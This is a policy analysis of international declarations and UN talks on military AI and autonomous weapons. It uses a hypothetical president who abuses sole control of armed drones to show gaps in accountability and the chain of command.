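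### When the senior official is the source of the abuse

Take a president who is also his country's defense minister. He abolishes the ministry's review board and gives his own office the sole power to approve armed drones, send them on missions and switch them off. His government endorses the declaration. It could defend the arrangement like this:

- A senior official oversees the drones, because the president does so himself.
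- The ministry's lawyers have reviewed them for use in border defense.
- The operators have completed their training.
- Defense personnel can audit how the engineers built the drones.
- The drones have an off switch, which is in the president's office.

A year later he orders the drones to fire on striking miners. The order violates international human rights law, and therefore the declaration's general requirement to comply with international law. But his government had complied with every measure until he gave the order, and nothing in the declaration gives anyone else the power to stop him. The auditors can do little, because they work for him. Steene and Jenks write that the measure on auditing was not meant to let anyone outside the defense establishment examine the systems.

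The declaration's introduction requires military use of AI to be accountable, including by keeping it "within a responsible human chain of command and control". This would rule out a machine that gave itself missions. The president's arrangement would be ruled out only if "responsible" means the person at the top must answer to a court or a parliament, and the declaration does not specify whom anyone must answer to.

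The declaration also does not specify which chain of command counts when a country has rival authorities. Libya was among the early endorsers, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Rival authorities in the country's west and east have each had their own forces, and each could claim that its drones operate within a responsible human chain of command.

### Who has endorsed it, and where the United States stands

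The number of endorsing states rose from 32 to 45 within two weeks in November 2023, with China "notably absent", Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. It reached 58 a year later. The Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026 and reported no US withdrawal.

The United States therefore still appears to endorse the declaration, but it has become less willing to join new ones. It has long opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and preferred voluntary guidelines. But in February 2026 it also declined to sign voluntary guidelines at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

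### Three summit texts

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" | "States and individuals" remain accountable, including for omissions |
| Human involvement | "human oversight", given people's limited time and capacities | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Software should "support, not replace" human judgment |
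| Chain of command | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Should be "clear", to ensure individual responsibility |
| Deactivation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Endorsements | 57 governments | More than 60 states | 45 states by July 2026 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

The Hague text, REAIM (2023), mostly lists things that governments recognize or encourage. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it, and the organizers had not invited Russia. The Seoul text is firmer about machines and also calls for security measures to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring military AI. That wording seems aimed at terrorists and smugglers more than at a government that already owns the weapons.

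The A Coruña text, REAIM Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three. It encourages states to keep audit trails and to prepare for investigations after an operation, using digital forensics if necessary. It also suggests that departments name a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. These measures would help investigators prove who sent the drones against the miners, if someone independent could see the records.

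The president's chain of command would be unusually clear, since every order comes from one office, but it would not divide authority between officials. He could also appoint himself or a friend as the focal point. None of the three summit texts asks a state to have one official approve a system and another order its use, or to give anyone outside the chain of command a means of stopping it.

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. The Spanish foreign ministry's list of signatories, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later grew to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Pakistan and Ukraine but not Russia, India or Israel. RSIS, a Singapore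 institute, writes in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that the summit took place later than planned and lost momentum. It ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth.

### The UN resolutions and the talks in Geneva

The UN General Assembly has adopted separate resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the general ones, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025, to bring ideas from the summits to more countries. Resolution 80/58 also called for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva. The most recent resolution on autonomous weapons goes further and calls for states to negotiate an instrument on such weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported it in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. These resolutions are recommendations and leave each government to decide who commands its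 weapons.

The negotiations would probably take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles that include a responsible chain of human command, much like the later US declaration. A group of government experts then spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument". Their mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be binding.

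The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, which resembles the American definition. The experts had more difficulty with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants at a January 2026 consultation complained that the draft had dropped agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability. Without traceability, an investigator may be unable to work out whose order a weapon followed.

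All 128 states accepted a final text in September 2026, according to the Dutch foreign minister, quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The states disagreed about what it meant. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control.

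The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished after four in the morning on the 21st. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. That is a step beyond drafting elements, but it is less than most participants wanted:

- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.
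- Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.
- Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty protocol, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Reuters reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Some observers would prefer that governments negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the main producers of autonomous weapons might stay out.

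A binding protocol requiring human control would not by itself constrain the president with the drones, because he is the human who controls them. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. This would affect him much more, since he would lose the weapons he needed against the miners. However, the convention applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. A protocol under it might therefore stop his army from using such weapons in a civil war but not against a strike.

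### Do declarations change what armies do?

Supporters of voluntary declarations expect them to work by bringing officials together regularly, so that they start to use the same terms, compare procedures and notice when their own country lacks one. The endorsing states held their first full meeting in March 2024, where 161 participants from 60 countries planned three working groups, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair the groups. Such meetings cost little and can reach governments that would never sign a treaty.

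Shared wording has spread. The American principles of 2020 shaped NATO's in 2021, and Steene and Jenks trace the declaration's measure on bias to both sets of principles. There is less agreement on definitions, and the declaration accepts that "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" are open to "a range of interpretations".

There is much less evidence that armies have changed their practice. Britain endorsed the declaration in 2023 and published JSP 936, which makes named officers responsible for AI, the following year. But its defence ministry had already published principles for military AI in 2022, so the declaration probably had little influence on JSP 936. The United States already had its senior review in place in 2012, long before it recommended something similar to other countries. It has also been slow to carry out its own plan for responsible AI, as the Government Accountability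 Office's audit showed.

Critics think voluntary texts do too little good and also cause harm. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the first version of the declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" work on a treaty. A government can point to the declaration when it argues that a treaty is unnecessary, but the United States opposed a treaty for years before it wrote the declaration, and Russia did not need a declaration to block stronger language in Geneva.

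The more serious objection is that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but the declaration sets no deadline or format and provides for no inspections. If Hegseth removed the senior review from Directive 3000.09, the United States could still claim to comply as long as some senior official oversaw the weapons, and allies who complained could not show that it had broken a promise.

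The declaration is probably most useful in countries with a working parliament, where a legislator can ask the defense ministry which official oversees its autonomous weapons, whether that official can refuse to approve a weapon, and who could stop the official from misusing it. The declaration directly supports only the first question, but a minister who has endorsed it will find it awkward to refuse to answer the others.
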